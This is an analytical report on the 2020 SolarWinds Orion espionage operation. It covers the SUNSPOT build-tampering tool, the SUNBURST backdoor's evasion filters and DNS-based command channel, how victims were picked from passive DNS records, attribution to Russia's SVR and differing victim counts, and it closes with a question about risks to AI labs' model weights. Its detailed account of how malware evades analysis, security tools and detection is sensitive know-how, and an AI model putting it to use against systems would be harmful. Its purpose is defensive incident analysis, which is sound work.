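# The SolarWinds Orion Compromise as Evidence of Selective State Espionage Through Trusted Vendors

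## What happened in the SolarWinds case, and the terms needed to follow it

The SolarWinds compromise was an espionage operation that became public in December 2020. SolarWinds, a software company based in Austin, Texas, made Orion, a commercial product that companies and government agencies use to monitor their computer networks. Hackers hid a backdoor, a concealed means of remote access, in several Orion releases, and up to 18,000 organisations downloaded those releases as ordinary updates. The hackers made further use of the backdoor in perhaps a hundred of these organisations. The US and British governments hold Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, responsible.

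### Orion and its updates

Orion tracks the performance of servers, applications and network equipment from one place, and administrators can also use it to reconfigure that equipment. To do this, it needs accounts on the machines it monitors. Administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated as the investigation went on.

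That makes an Orion server a very good foothold for an intruder, who gains working credentials for much of the network and a fair picture of what the organisation runs. The server also exchanges traffic with other machines all day, so a little more attracts no notice. SolarWinds' customers were also valuable targets. The company claimed on its website that the Pentagon, the State Department and more than 425 of the Fortune 500 used its products, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Says 18,000 Customers May Have Used Compromised Orion Product*. Roughly 33,000 customers had Orion itself.

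SolarWinds was a trusted vendor, meaning a supplier whose software, staff or credentials a customer lets inside its defences. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker breaks into such a supplier to reach its customers. Software updates suit this purpose because the standard security advice is to install them promptly. Senator Marco Rubio complained at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the operation had exploited that advice.

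The attackers inserted the backdoor during one of the steps that take an update from the programmer to the customer. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and keep it in a shared repository. A build system, which is a set of machines, automatically turns the source code into a finished program. The company then applies code signing, which attaches a cryptographic mark to the program. The customer's computer checks this mark to confirm that the program came from its publisher and that nobody has altered it since signing. The customer then installs the program.

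The operators used a program that investigators call SUNSPOT to insert a backdoor, called SUNBURST, at the build stage. SolarWinds reported in May 2021 that they had not modified its source code repository, so a programmer rereading the company's code would have seen nothing wrong. After the build, SolarWinds signed the altered program with its genuine certificate. The signature was valid because it only showed that the program had not changed since signing, and the tampering came earlier.

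Once installed, SUNBURST reported to a control server, a machine the operators used to receive reports and send orders. It sent its first reports inside Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, the routine queries a computer makes to turn an internet name into a numerical address. Some companies store logs of these lookups, called passive DNS records. Analysts later decoded SUNBURST's reports from those logs, which provided much of the evidence about whom the operators picked.

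### Timeline

- January 2019: the operators were probably inside SolarWinds' network by this month. The company's May 2021 account put their access to its development environment and internal systems at least nine months before the test of October 2019.
- October 2019: the operators tested their method by inserting harmless code into an Orion release.
- 20 February 2020: an updated version of the inserting program began to put SUNBURST into Orion builds.
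- March to June 2020: SolarWinds released the backdoored versions to customers.
- June 2020: the operators removed their malicious code from SolarWinds' environment. The copies that customers had already installed stayed where they were.
- 12 and 13 December 2020: SolarWinds learned of the compromise on the 12th. A day later FireEye, a security firm that had been investigating a break-in at its own offices, published FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), and CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products.
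- 5 January 2021: US agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin".
- 15 April 2021: the US and British governments named the SVR.

The date the intrusion began is the least certain. The timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021 started in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found by then. Four months later, after they had gone through far more data, the start moved back to January 2019. The Independent reported that Sudhakar Ramakrishna, the chief executive, told a conference the hackers had been doing "very early recon activities" that month. TechTarget (2021) quoted more tentative wording from the same event, that they "may have been" there. SolarWinds never established how the hackers got in. The three leading possibilities were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a deceptive message to an employee.

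The operators moved slowly, even on the cautious reading. If the January date is correct, they spent about thirteen months inside the company before the first backdoored build, including four months after a test had shown that the method worked.

### Who did it

The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service and a successor to part of the KGB. Its usual targets are governments, diplomats, think tanks, and healthcare and energy organisations, according to the UK government's *Russia*, released on 15 April 2021. Security firms track its hackers under many names. MITRE's *APT29*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking groups, lists Nobelium, UNC2452, Dark Halo and several more. Microsoft's current name is Midnight Blizzard. The firms believe all these names refer to the same people.

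Official attribution came in steps. In December 2020 the public evidence was thin, and Recorded Future (2020), a threat intelligence company, called the attribution "messy" because the press was citing unnamed officials while the firms with technical access had given the intruder a new label. The January statement was the US government's first formal attribution. Tucker and Bajak (2021), in *Hack of federal agencies 'likely Russian in origin,' say security agencies*, noted that it contradicted President Trump, who had suggested that China was responsible. In April, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) named the SVR and reported that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave the British assessment as "highly likely" in *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds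 compromise* (2021). Neither government set out its evidence in these announcements, so readers have to take the assessments on trust or look to the companies that handled the intrusions.

The companies agreed less than the governments did about who was responsible. At the Senate hearing in February 2021, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said there was substantial evidence that it was the SVR and none that it was anyone else. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, said the intrusion matched no group in seventeen years of his firm's case files, and the intelligence agencies and companies he asked had never seen the attackers' internet addresses in use. He thought it looked most like Russian espionage, and unlike Chinese, Iranian or North Korean espionage. The operators had scrubbed identifying marks from their tools, and George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, the firm SolarWinds had hired to investigate,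 could neither corroborate the Russian attribution nor find anything against it.

All three were sure that a state was behind it, which is easier to establish than that the state was Russia. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a US counterintelligence primer, notes that the complexity and cost of such operations often point to states. This reduces the number of likely suspects but doesn't identify Russia.

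In 2022 Mandiant, the new name of Mandia's company, concluded that the unlabelled intruder was APT29. It based this on data from its own investigations and a long comparison with what it knew of the group, according to Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (2022). This conclusion carries more weight than another official statement would, because the firm had investigated the intrusions itself and had declined to make the match for more than a year.

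Russia has consistently denied involvement. KUNC's *Russia's Reaction To Allegations Of Cyberattack On U.S. Federal Agencies* (2020) reported that its embassy in Washington issued a denial on the day of the disclosure and that the Kremlin called the accusations groundless. In May 2021 the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that he was flattered but could not take credit for other people's work. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, he hinted that the tactics resembled those of American and British agencies. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied in BBC News' *SolarWinds hack* that the techniques fitted many years of SVR activity and that the victims were mostly important American targets. The United States had no obvious reason to attack them. Naryshkin gave no evidence beyond the claimed resemblance, and nothing made public since has pointed to another culprit.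 The attribution is about as firm as it can be while the governments behind it keep their best evidence secret.

### Spying and sabotage

Espionage aims to copy information without disrupting the victim's systems, while sabotage damages or disables them. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued by US agencies in January, classed the SolarWinds operation as intelligence gathering. Witnesses at the Senate hearing described theft of emails, documents and source code, but did not describe any sabotage.

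The same access can be used for both espionage and disruption. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the United States was punishing a kind of spying that it also practises. An official answered that an intruder can move from espionage to disruption faster than any defender can respond. The official also cited the breadth of the compromise and the cost of the clean-up, which fell mostly on private companies.

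In a related complaint, Smith told the senators that the operators had weakened thousands of places to get into a few, like a burglar who wants to enter one apartment and switches off every alarm in the city. He called this reckless and indiscriminate, which seems a fair description of how the backdoor spread. Kurtz testified that the operators were selective in activating the backdoor, but that selectivity applies only to what they did after it had arrived.

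### Exposed, selected and entered organisations

Press reports and even official statements use "affected", "compromised" and "hacked" for very different situations. The differences matter a great deal to any claim about selectivity, so this section uses three terms to distinguish them.

An exposed organisation is one that installed an Orion update containing SUNBURST. The US Internal Revenue Service is an example. It told Senator Ron Wyden that it had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could never contact the operators. The figure of 18,000 is an upper limit on the number of exposed organisations, because SolarWinds derived it from download records, which include customers who never installed the update.

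A selected organisation is an exposed organisation where the operators ordered the backdoor to open a second channel. SUNBURST automatically sent a first report to its control server wherever it ran and could reach the internet, but it opened the second channel only if the operators decided it should. FireEye must have been a selected organisation, since Mandia testified that the attackers came in through the Orion backdoor.

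An entered organisation is one in which the operators are known to have worked by hand, however they got in. FireEye also fits this definition. The intruders stole credentials, went through email and documents, and took tools that the firm used to test its clients' security. An organisation can be entered without having been exposed. CISA's alert cites a case from the security firm Volexity in which the same group used a stolen secret key to get past the second login check on an email system. In other cases, CISA found that intruders had got in through a guessed password or a poorly protected administrator account.

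CISA's advice to network owners made a similar distinction. If the malicious file was present but nothing had happened beyond the automatic first report, owners could rebuild the Orion server and carry on. If there were signs of a second channel or other follow-on activity, they had to assume that the intruders were inside, and might need to rebuild the whole environment.

Two similar totals show how easily selected organisations can be confused with entered ones. In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated from DNS data that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked through SUNBURST, so its figure is really an estimate of selected organisations. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported the White House's figure of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose files and email the hackers could reach. That is a count of entered organisations,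 some of which may never have run Orion.

### The question for AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable possessions because anyone who copies them can run the model.

AI labs are of obvious interest to foreign intelligence services, and they depend on outside suppliers' software much as SolarWinds' customers did. What do the patience and selectivity of the SolarWinds operators show about how states use trusted vendors, and what does that mean for the labs?

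## What the malicious code shows about planning and selection

### The test of autumn 2019

The earliest code the operators are known to have put into Orion was harmless. Adam Meyers, who led CrowdStrike's forensic work for SolarWinds, traced one fragment to 12 September 2019. He explained in NPR's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* that it checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. The security firm ReversingLabs found another trace in an Orion file dated 10 October 2019, an empty class (a named container for code) that held the backdoor by March 2020.

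SolarWinds sent the October release to customers, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The operators could then see whether inserted code would get through the build, be signed and reach customers without anyone objecting. A programmer who found the fragment would probably have taken it for leftover code, whereas the discovery of a working backdoor at the same stage would have ended the operation.

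NPR reported that the hackers then disappeared for five months. The pause may have been shorter, since the timeline in TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* has the test insertions running through November. The hackers probably had much to do during the pause. The finished backdoor ran to roughly 4,000 lines, by Pearce's count in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, and the operators also updated the program that inserted it. They also needed control servers, and six of the 29 domain names listed in DomainTools' *Change in Perspective on the Utility of SUNBURST-Related Network Indicators* (2021) date from between September 2019 and January 2020. These dates are only a rough guide, because the operators seem to have taken over some names from earlier owners.

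The operators' test of the delivery route is good evidence of planning. They were willing to check that the whole route worked before risking anything on it, and to wait months longer for any intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was restraint and how much was ordinary development work. The test has no bearing on selection, because every customer who took the release received the same code.

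### How SUNSPOT altered the build

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes in detail the program of the same name that inserted the real backdoor. The program started whenever the build server did, under a name resembling that of a genuine Windows program. Once a second, it checked whether the Microsoft tool that turns source code into a finished product was running. If it was, SUNSPOT read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether it was building Orion, and left other builds alone.

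During an Orion build, SUNSPOT computed a fingerprint of one source file and compared it with the value the attackers expected. It ran a similar check on the altered version it carried. If both matched, it backed up the original and put the altered file in its place. The build tool then read the altered file as if a SolarWinds programmer had written it. When the tool finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

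The fingerprint check helped the operators avoid a failed build, which programmers would have investigated. If someone at SolarWinds had since edited that file, the operators' altered version might no longer have worked with the rest of the code, and SUNSPOT would have left the build unmodified. The operators evidently preferred missing a chance to compromise a release to causing an error message. They also suppressed the warnings that their added lines might have produced.

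The attackers also planned how to stop SUNSPOT. Killing it in the middle of a swap could have left a half-altered file behind, so they gave it a quiet stop signal that let it finish any swap in progress before quitting. SUNSPOT also kept an encrypted log, disguised as another company's, which recorded errors only as numbered steps, so a SolarWinds engineer who managed to open it would have learned very little.

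Nearly all of this shows secrecy, and only the choice of product shows selection. The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike examined looked only for Orion, and SolarWinds found SUNBURST in none of its more than 70 other products, although the operators had been in its development environment for months. Meyers told NPR that the code "could have been reconfigured for any number of software products". If so, the operators could have spread their backdoor more widely but chose one product that sits in the middle of its customers' networks. SUNSPOT did not distinguish among that product's customers.

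### Why the signature was valid

SUNSPOT altered the build server's own copy of the source code only while a build was running, so the code in SolarWinds' repository stayed clean. The company's systems compiled the altered copy and then signed the result like any other release.

The timing supports this account, because ReversingLabs found that the program was signed within a minute of being compiled, which left no time for anyone to swap the finished program and adjust its records to match. The signing time came from a server outside SolarWinds, so the intruders could not have forged it. ReversingLabs could not tell from such records whether the intruders had changed the repository or only the build machine, but the discovery of SUNSPOT pointed to the build machine.

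The intruders also disguised the backdoor well within the finished program. They copied Orion's naming conventions and reused the names of real Orion functions, which ReversingLabs took as a sign that they knew the code base well. They had probably stolen the source code. SolarWinds found that the intruders had created and moved files. It could not recover the contents, but believes the files contained source code for Orion and other products.

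ReversingLabs thought the disguise was meant for SolarWinds' developers. That is less convincing now, because developers reading the clean repository would never have seen the backdoor. The disguise would have been more useful against an outsider taking the finished program apart or an engineer tracing a fault in it. The attackers also scrambled the phrases that security teams commonly search for. This made automated searches less likely to flag the code, but scrambled text looks odd to a human reader.

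### SUNBURST's filters

Once a customer had installed the update, SUNBURST ran a series of checks before it contacted anyone. FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes these checks. The first notable one kept SUNBURST inactive until its own file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold picked at random. Anyone who tested the update for a few days on an isolated machine would have seen normal behaviour, and an administrator would have had little reason to link strange traffic to an update installed two weeks earlier.

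The two-week wait did not always delay the operators. Symantec's *Raindrop* describes an organisation that installed the backdoored update in early July 2020 and had a second malicious tool on one of its computers the next day. This was probably because SUNBURST measured the wait from the date on its file. ReversingLabs found that the update package preserved that date from the build, so for a customer who installed an old release, the two weeks would already have passed. Because the wait applied to everyone, it is evidence of secrecy and patience but not of selection.

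SUNBURST next checked whether the computer belonged to a Windows domain, the central directory through which an organisation manages its machines and accounts, and stopped if it did not. This ruled out many of the standalone computers on which researchers examine suspicious software. It also confined the backdoor to managed networks, but this selected targets only very roughly, because nearly every real Orion customer would have passed the check.

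SUNBURST also stopped if the domain's name was on a short built-in list. Eckels and colleagues suspect that these were SolarWinds' internal domains, and several of the names suggest laboratories or development networks. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (Solorigate is Microsoft's name for SUNBURST) adds that the backdoor avoided any domain that looked like a test network. SolarWinds' engineers were best placed to notice unusual Orion traffic, so keeping the backdoor quiet on their machines was a sensible precaution against discovery. It is not evidence of which customers the operators wanted.

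SUNBURST responded to security tools in two ways. If it found certain analysis programs running, it paused and tried again later. If it found certain security services, it changed a setting so that they would not start after the next reboot, and from then on it ignored them. Running a listed product therefore did not guarantee safety, as Eckels and colleagues point out. When the operators later told the backdoor to quit, it tried to restore the settings, according to Symantec's *SolarWinds*. All of these steps, including the attempt to restore the settings, were meant to preserve secrecy.

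These filters all work by exclusion. The published analyses describe a list of domains to avoid and lists of security tools to watch for, but no list of wanted organisations. Leaving out such a list was good practice, since anyone who extracted it from the backdoor would have learned what the operators were after. Its absence also means that the operators chose their victims outside the malware, using information that SUNBURST sent them.

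### Reports and orders

When the checks passed, SUNBURST looked up a hostname the operators controlled, with the victim's domain name encoded in its first part. The organisation's DNS system forwarded the query to the operators' server like any other lookup. SUNBURST split long domain names across several lookups of 14 characters each, according to Symantec. It then reported on the security products it had found. Each installation had its own ID number, so the operators could track thousands of them separately.

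The clearest sign of selection in the code is that the backdoor sent the victim's domain name before doing anything else. A domain name often identifies the network's owner, and a backdoor meant to be used everywhere would have had little need to send it first. FireEye's first report described it as a way to target victims selectively. Meyers told NPR that intruders who break into so many networks at once have trouble deciding where to start, and that a brief profile of each victim solves that problem.

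The replies looked like ordinary DNS answers, each containing a numerical address. SUNBURST never connected to these addresses. It treated the range that an address fell into as an order, and the operators used ranges belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, possibly to avoid attracting notice. Symantec counted five orders, including one that reset the backdoor to its starting state. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, by a Swedish network-forensics firm, concentrates on the three that decided an organisation's fate:

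- Keep waiting. This was the default, and Netresec takes it to mean that the operators had not yet decided whether the organisation interested them.
- Shut down for good. SUNBURST recorded this order in one of Orion's own settings files and would not run again unless someone changed the setting.
- Open the second channel. SUNBURST asked for the name of another control server and began to take detailed commands from it over web traffic, such as to copy files or run programs.

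The last order took two replies. The first marked the installation as chosen, and the next gave the name of the second server. SUNBURST ignored any server name that arrived without the mark. Accidental activation was therefore very unlikely, and a person either picked each selected organisation or wrote a rule that it met.

A reply also set the delay before the next check-in. Netresec lists eight settings, from roughly an hour to a month. Long delays made the malware harder to spot, since an infected machine might make only one odd lookup a month. They also let the operators keep an organisation in reserve while they attended to others. An installation the operators had marked for the second channel checked back within one to three minutes.

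Netresec decoded the full exchange for one company that the operators chose not to pursue. SUNBURST sent its first lookup, which contained the company's domain name, just after midnight GMT on 4 July 2020. The operators' server replied with an instruction to wait an hour. SUNBURST then reported that the security product Carbon Black was running. The server's next three replies each instructed it to wait about a day, and SUNBURST reported nothing new between them. On 7 July the server ordered it to shut down.

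In most exposed organisations the backdoor never moved to a second channel, and Eckels and colleagues found that the operators disabled it in those they did not want. This is stronger evidence of selectivity than inactivity would have been, because it meant giving up access. Operators who simply lacked the time to exploit a network could have left its backdoor on a monthly check-in and come back later. But the shutdowns served secrecy as much as selection, since every live backdoor was another chance of discovery.

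A shut-down setting in the backdoor does not prove that the operators went no further. Eckels and colleagues warn that the operators may have given the shut-down order because an organisation was of no interest or because they had finished there. After the disclosure, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also redirected the backdoor's lookups to a server that replied with the same order. If an investigator found the setting on a machine in January 2021, that server might have caused it.

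Microsoft estimated that the operators spent "a month or so" selecting victims and preparing tools and servers for them, and that manual work most likely began as early as May. It inferred this from the late-March release, the two-week wait and the removal of the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems in June. It had no direct record of the selection process for this estimate. By July, the operators could go from a new installation to a second tool in a day, as the Symantec case shows. They may have already known they wanted that organisation, or they may have become quicker.

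### Keeping the later tools apart

In selected organisations, the operators used the backdoor to bring in other tools for working inside the network. The main one was Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate intruders. The operators hid it inside custom loaders, small programs that unpack another program in the computer's memory. Investigators named two of these loaders Teardrop and Raindrop.

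The handover from SUNBURST to a loader risked exposing the backdoor. Windows keeps track of which program starts which, so if Orion had launched the loader directly, anyone who caught the loader could have traced it back to Orion. Microsoft found that the operators avoided this by having SUNBURST put a loader and a short script on the machine, then set the script to run the next time an unrelated part of Windows started. The script launched the loader and erased the setting that had triggered it. Microsoft concluded that the operators expected to lose some of their later tools and wanted the backdoor to survive that loss.

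They also varied those tools from one machine to the next, changing file names, folders, dates, control servers and even the passwords on archives of stolen files. According to Microsoft, this took an "incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". They did it to stop a victim that found one infected computer from using it to find the others, and to make warnings between victims less useful.

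The attackers applied the same plan to their control servers. DomainTools describes three stages: a first server shared by every installation, a second that SUNBURST located through DNS, and a third for Cobalt Strike that was unique to each victim and perhaps to each machine. Blocking one victim's third-stage server would therefore have protected almost no other victims. The first server was the weak point because every installation reported to it.

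This separation was for secrecy, but it is also some evidence of selection. Preparing unique tools for every machine in 18,000 organisations would have been a huge job, so operators who worked this way presumably planned to enter only a few. The evidence would be stronger if they had built each tool by hand, but Microsoft thinks they probably generated the loaders from templates, and nobody outside the operation knows how much work each one took.

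The variation was also imperfect. Microsoft noticed that function names in many of the loaders began with the same two letters, and one loader still contained a file path from the machine it was built on. Three of the four Raindrop samples that Symantec had seen followed the same configuration patterns as a Teardrop sample. An analyst needed several samples to spot such similarities, ideally from different victims, and a single victim would rarely have had them.

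Separation also meant that an organisation could remove the backdoor and still have intruders. In the July case, Raindrop appeared eleven days after Teardrop, on a third computer where Symantec had seen no earlier malicious activity. That computer ran software for managing access to other machines. Symantec never saw SUNBURST deliver Raindrop directly, and believes the operators used Raindrop to spread across networks they were already inside. FireEye reported that the operators routinely removed their own backdoors once they could log in with legitimate credentials. They also often replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it and then restored the original, much as SUNSPOT did with the source file.

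The removal of SUNBURST from SolarWinds' build environment in June 2020 fits this pattern. Microsoft suggested that the operators had by then reached enough interesting targets and were turning to work inside them. If so, the removal was a sign of selection, because the operators gave up the chance to infect anyone who installed later releases. But it also removed evidence from the place where its discovery would have exposed the whole operation, and a careful operator might have done it for that reason alone.

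### Authors and motives

Investigators learned very little from the code about who wrote it. Meyers had hoped to find comments in Russian or Chinese, or at least revealing variable names, but he told NPR that the attackers had "washed the code". CrowdStrike noticed that the source code inside SUNSPOT had generic names and no comments, like the output of a tool that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. The attackers probably cleaned it before putting it on SolarWinds' server, so that even someone who found SUNSPOT and decrypted its contents would learn little about them.

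The security company Kaspersky found that SUNBURST shared features with an older backdoor called Kazuar (Rapid7, 2021). This could mean that the same people wrote both, that one group borrowed or bought code from another, or that one group planted the similarities to mislead investigators. The shared features alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Clock times are also weak evidence of where the operators worked. Microsoft found that they introduced their loaders between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Greenwich time. That is 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow, and it fits London office hours slightly better. Some loaders had creation dates later than their arrival on the victim's machine, so the operators had evidently falsified dates. The build date of 20 February 2020 inside SUNSPOT could also have been falsified, and it is believable mainly because it agrees with the rest of the timeline.

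The operators' motive is just as hard to determine from the code. SUNBURST could copy files to their server, which a spy would want, but it could also delete files, shut down programs and restart the machine. A saboteur would have wanted all of these commands, so the code would have looked the same if the operators had planned to wreck the networks they entered. The case for espionage depends on what they did inside those networks.

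The code also doesn't show who chose the targets. Analysts can see a domain name going out and an order coming back, but the decision was made on the operators' side. An intelligence officer might have compared each name with a list of priorities, or a technician might have sent the orders on someone else's instructions. A script could have handled the obvious cases, such as setting aside names that ended in ".gov". To work out the criteria, analysts had to reason backwards from the organisations that received the order to open the second channel.

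## Who was picked: network records and official counts

### How researchers read SUNBURST's reports

Passive DNS records show which hostname was looked up, when, and what address was returned, but usually not who looked it up. This hardly mattered for SUNBURST, because the malware encoded its report in the hostname itself, as a string of letters and digits that looked random.

Soon after the disclosure, defenders redirected all of SUNBURST's lookups to a reply that shut the malware down, so only earlier logs are useful for identifying who was picked. DomainTools' *A Post-Attack Analysis of the Scale and Scope of the SUNBURST Compromise* (2023) excludes any hostname that appears only with that reply. Those lookups probably came after the redirection, and curious researchers may have made up some of the hostnames.

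The attackers disguised the reports but barely encrypted them, so anyone who analyzed the backdoor's code could decode them. On 16 December, three days after the disclosure, RedDrip Team, a research group at the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, published its findings on how to do so, according to Cloudflare's *A quirk in the SUNBURST DGA algorithm* (2020). SUNBURST wrote some reports with a letter-for-letter substitution and others in a custom alphabet of 32 characters, each standing for five bits. It also scrambled some of the bits, but for one common kind of lookup, the hostname itself contained the key.

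The organisations the operators had selected were harder to identify. FireEye had published six hostnames that the operators' server had answered with the name of a second control server. Kaspersky researchers decoded all six but got no domain names. *Sunburst*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that SUNBURST used four kinds of lookup and put the victim's domain name in only two.

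All four kinds did contain the installation's ID number, so the researchers could search older lookups for the same ID and read the name there. Their sample had 1,722 DNS records from 964 installations. Three of FireEye's six hostnames matched, and these led to an American government body and an American telecommunications company with more than six million customers. Kaspersky withheld both names and warned that it couldn't be sure the operators had done anything further in either network.

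Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS*, first published on 4 January 2021, describes how to recognise a selected organisation using only the hostname in a DNS lookup. Lookups that include a time also include a single bit, which SUNBURST changed from 0 to 1 once the operators had marked the installation for the second channel. This is useful because Netresec had very few of the operators' replies to selected installations. The time is a count of half-hours since the start of 2010, so it dates each request to within half an hour.

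Two lookups from one machine in Pima County, Arizona, contain the fragments "central.pima.g" and "ov", which join to form "central.pima.gov". A third lookup has the same ID, a time of 22:30 GMT on 11 June 2020, and the bit set to 1. Pima County was the government body in Kaspersky's sample, and the telecommunications company was Cox.

### The 23 names

Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* came out on 25 January 2021. It used the most complete public collection its author had seen, more than 35,000 lookups assembled by a Twitter user called VriesHd. Installations on 23 internal domains had sent lookups with the bit set to 1. Going by the names alone, they fall roughly into these groups:

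- Ten look like technology or telecommunications companies. Two belong to Cisco, and the others point to Qualys, Fidelis, Palo Alto Networks, Cox, SAS, Logitech, Viasat and Microsoft.
- Seven look like public bodies, including Pima County, a Virginia state agency, a US Army network and what seems to be a European Union agency.
- Six are harder to group. One points to the oil company Chevron and one to a maker of windows. The other four, such as "fox.local" and "los.local", could belong to almost anyone.

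Netresec marked nine of the 23 as confirmed. The rest call for some caution because administrators can give an internal domain any name they like. Netresec notes, for example, that "nsanet.local" does not refer to the US National Security Agency, although it looks as if it does. Security Affairs accompanied one early list of victims with a quoted warning that readers could "only assume" which organisation a name belonged to.

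Faulty methods also led to published errors. Truesec, a security firm, used replies from the operators' server to compile an early list of organisations the operators might have selected. Kaspersky ICS CERT, Kaspersky's industrial systems team, shared the list in *SunBurst industrial victims* (2021). Two days later, the team added a note that the list was incorrect, as Netresec had pointed out.

Two of the 23 names belong to Cisco, so the list covers fewer than 23 organisations. Netresec lists 28 selected installations in all, because Pima County had three, the Virginia agency had two, and two others left no readable name. Between 14 May and 24 July 2020, 26 of the 28 first requested a second control server. These dates support Microsoft's estimate that manual work began as early as May.

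Some installations requested a second server repeatedly. One at Cisco did so in mid-May, on 1 June and twice in mid-July, and one at the Virginia agency did so on six days between 29 June and 28 July. Eckels and colleagues found that the operators could return an active backdoor to its waiting state and would then have to reactivate it to use it again. The repeated requests may therefore mean that operators returned to the same network over weeks or months, which would be good evidence of patience. They could also mean that the second channel kept failing.

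Netresec estimated that about 99.5% of installed backdoors were never selected, but did not publish the calculation. That would mean about 90 of 18,000 installations were selected. SolarWinds later put the number at "fewer than 100" customers, based on a sample of DNS data. The two results agree well, but they may rely on many of the same logs. If so, the second only weakly confirms the first.

If about 90 organisations were selected, only around a quarter of them appear in the public logs. FireEye was certainly selected, but none of the 23 names in the logs is recognisably FireEye's. The organisations in the logs are also not a random sample, because their appearance depends on which DNS servers somebody happened to be logging.

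About 100 Kaspersky customers had the backdoored package, and as far as the company could tell, the operators had selected none of them. This finding is less informative than it seems, because if the operators selected one installation in 200, a random sample of 100 would contain no selected ones about 60% of the time.

### A window maker and Microsoft

In two of the 23 cases, the operators seem to have made a mistake and then corrected it. In May 2020, SUNBURST sent the name of a network, "WincoreWindows.local", in two pieces, "WincoreW" and "indows.local". On 22 May it reported that it had found none of the security products it checked for. On 26 May the same installation requested the name of a second control server, so the operators had selected it by then. According to Netresec, the network belonged to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors.

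On 20 June another installation reported from "wctc.msft", also without any of the listed security products. MSFT is Microsoft's stock symbol. The installation checked in with nothing new on 21 and 22 June, then requested a second server too on 23 June, four weeks after the window maker's request.

Netresec concluded that the operators were targeting Microsoft, mistook the window maker for it, realized their error and later found a better candidate. The logs show the names, the dates and the two selections, but the motive and the discovery of the error are inferences. Microsoft's ownership of "wctc.msft" is also an inference, though a fairly safe one, because Microsoft has confirmed that it found the backdoored Orion files in its own network. The mistake is easy to believe, since a Russian intelligence service has no obvious use for a regional window company.

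The public logs contain only one request for a second server from the installation at the window maker. This may mean the operators looked and lost interest, but it is weak evidence because Logitech and Chevron also appear only once.

If Netresec is right, the operators chose targets using only the internal domain name, a partial list of security software and possibly the network's public internet address. Netresec's *Extracting Security Products from SUNBURST DNS Beacons* counted 150 reports of Windows Defender, 32 of ESET and 25 of CrowdStrike's product in the public data, but SUNBURST did not report on Kaspersky, McAfee, Symantec or several other large vendors. A machine that reported no security products could therefore still have been protected.

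The operators may have had better information about SolarWinds' customers. The company found that they had moved a file that may have contained data from its customer portal, which stored customers' names and billing addresses. Looking up Wincore in that data would presumably have shown that it was a window maker, so either the file didn't contain the data or the operators didn't check it before sending the order.

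A person skimming a long list of names could easily have made this mistake, and so could a script that searched for "windows" and "msft". The gaps of three or four days between first report and selection point slightly towards a person, since a script could have replied at once, but somebody might have run a script only every few days. In either case, a person had probably decided to look for Microsoft.

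"Nsanet.local" may be another example of the same error. It is the earliest selection in the public logs, on 14 May, and anyone looking for the National Security Agency would have noticed its name. Netresec does not draw this conclusion, and the operators may have been interested in the domain's real owner. If the operators did make such mistakes, the number of organisations selected slightly overstates the number they meant to target.

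### Reconciling the counts

Published victim counts range from nine to 33,000. The largest are in SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated the day after the disclosure. Three days later, Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020) gave an early count of organisations that the operators had pursued further. Turton's Bloomberg story, *Global cos, govt agencies among 200 victims of suspected Russian hacking* (2020), put the number much higher. In January, Myre (2021), of the American broadcaster NPR, cited a still higher figure from the New York Times. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave the US government's fullest count in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021).

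| Source | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 14 December 2020 | About 33,000 | Orion customers with active maintenance contracts whom the company notified |
| SolarWinds | 14 December 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 | Customers that may have installed a backdoored release: an upper limit on exposed organisations |
| Microsoft | 17 December 2020 | More than 40 | Microsoft's own customers that the attackers had gone on to compromise |
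| Turton | December 2020 | At least 200 | Organisations hacked, on a broad definition |
| Turton | December 2020 | More than 1,000 | Customers whose backdoor contacted a "second stage" server |
| Myre, relaying The New York Times | January 2021 | Up to 250 | Organisations reached through several layers of suppliers |
| CISA, with the FBI, ODNI and NSA | 5 January 2021 | Fewer than ten | US government agencies with follow-on activity |
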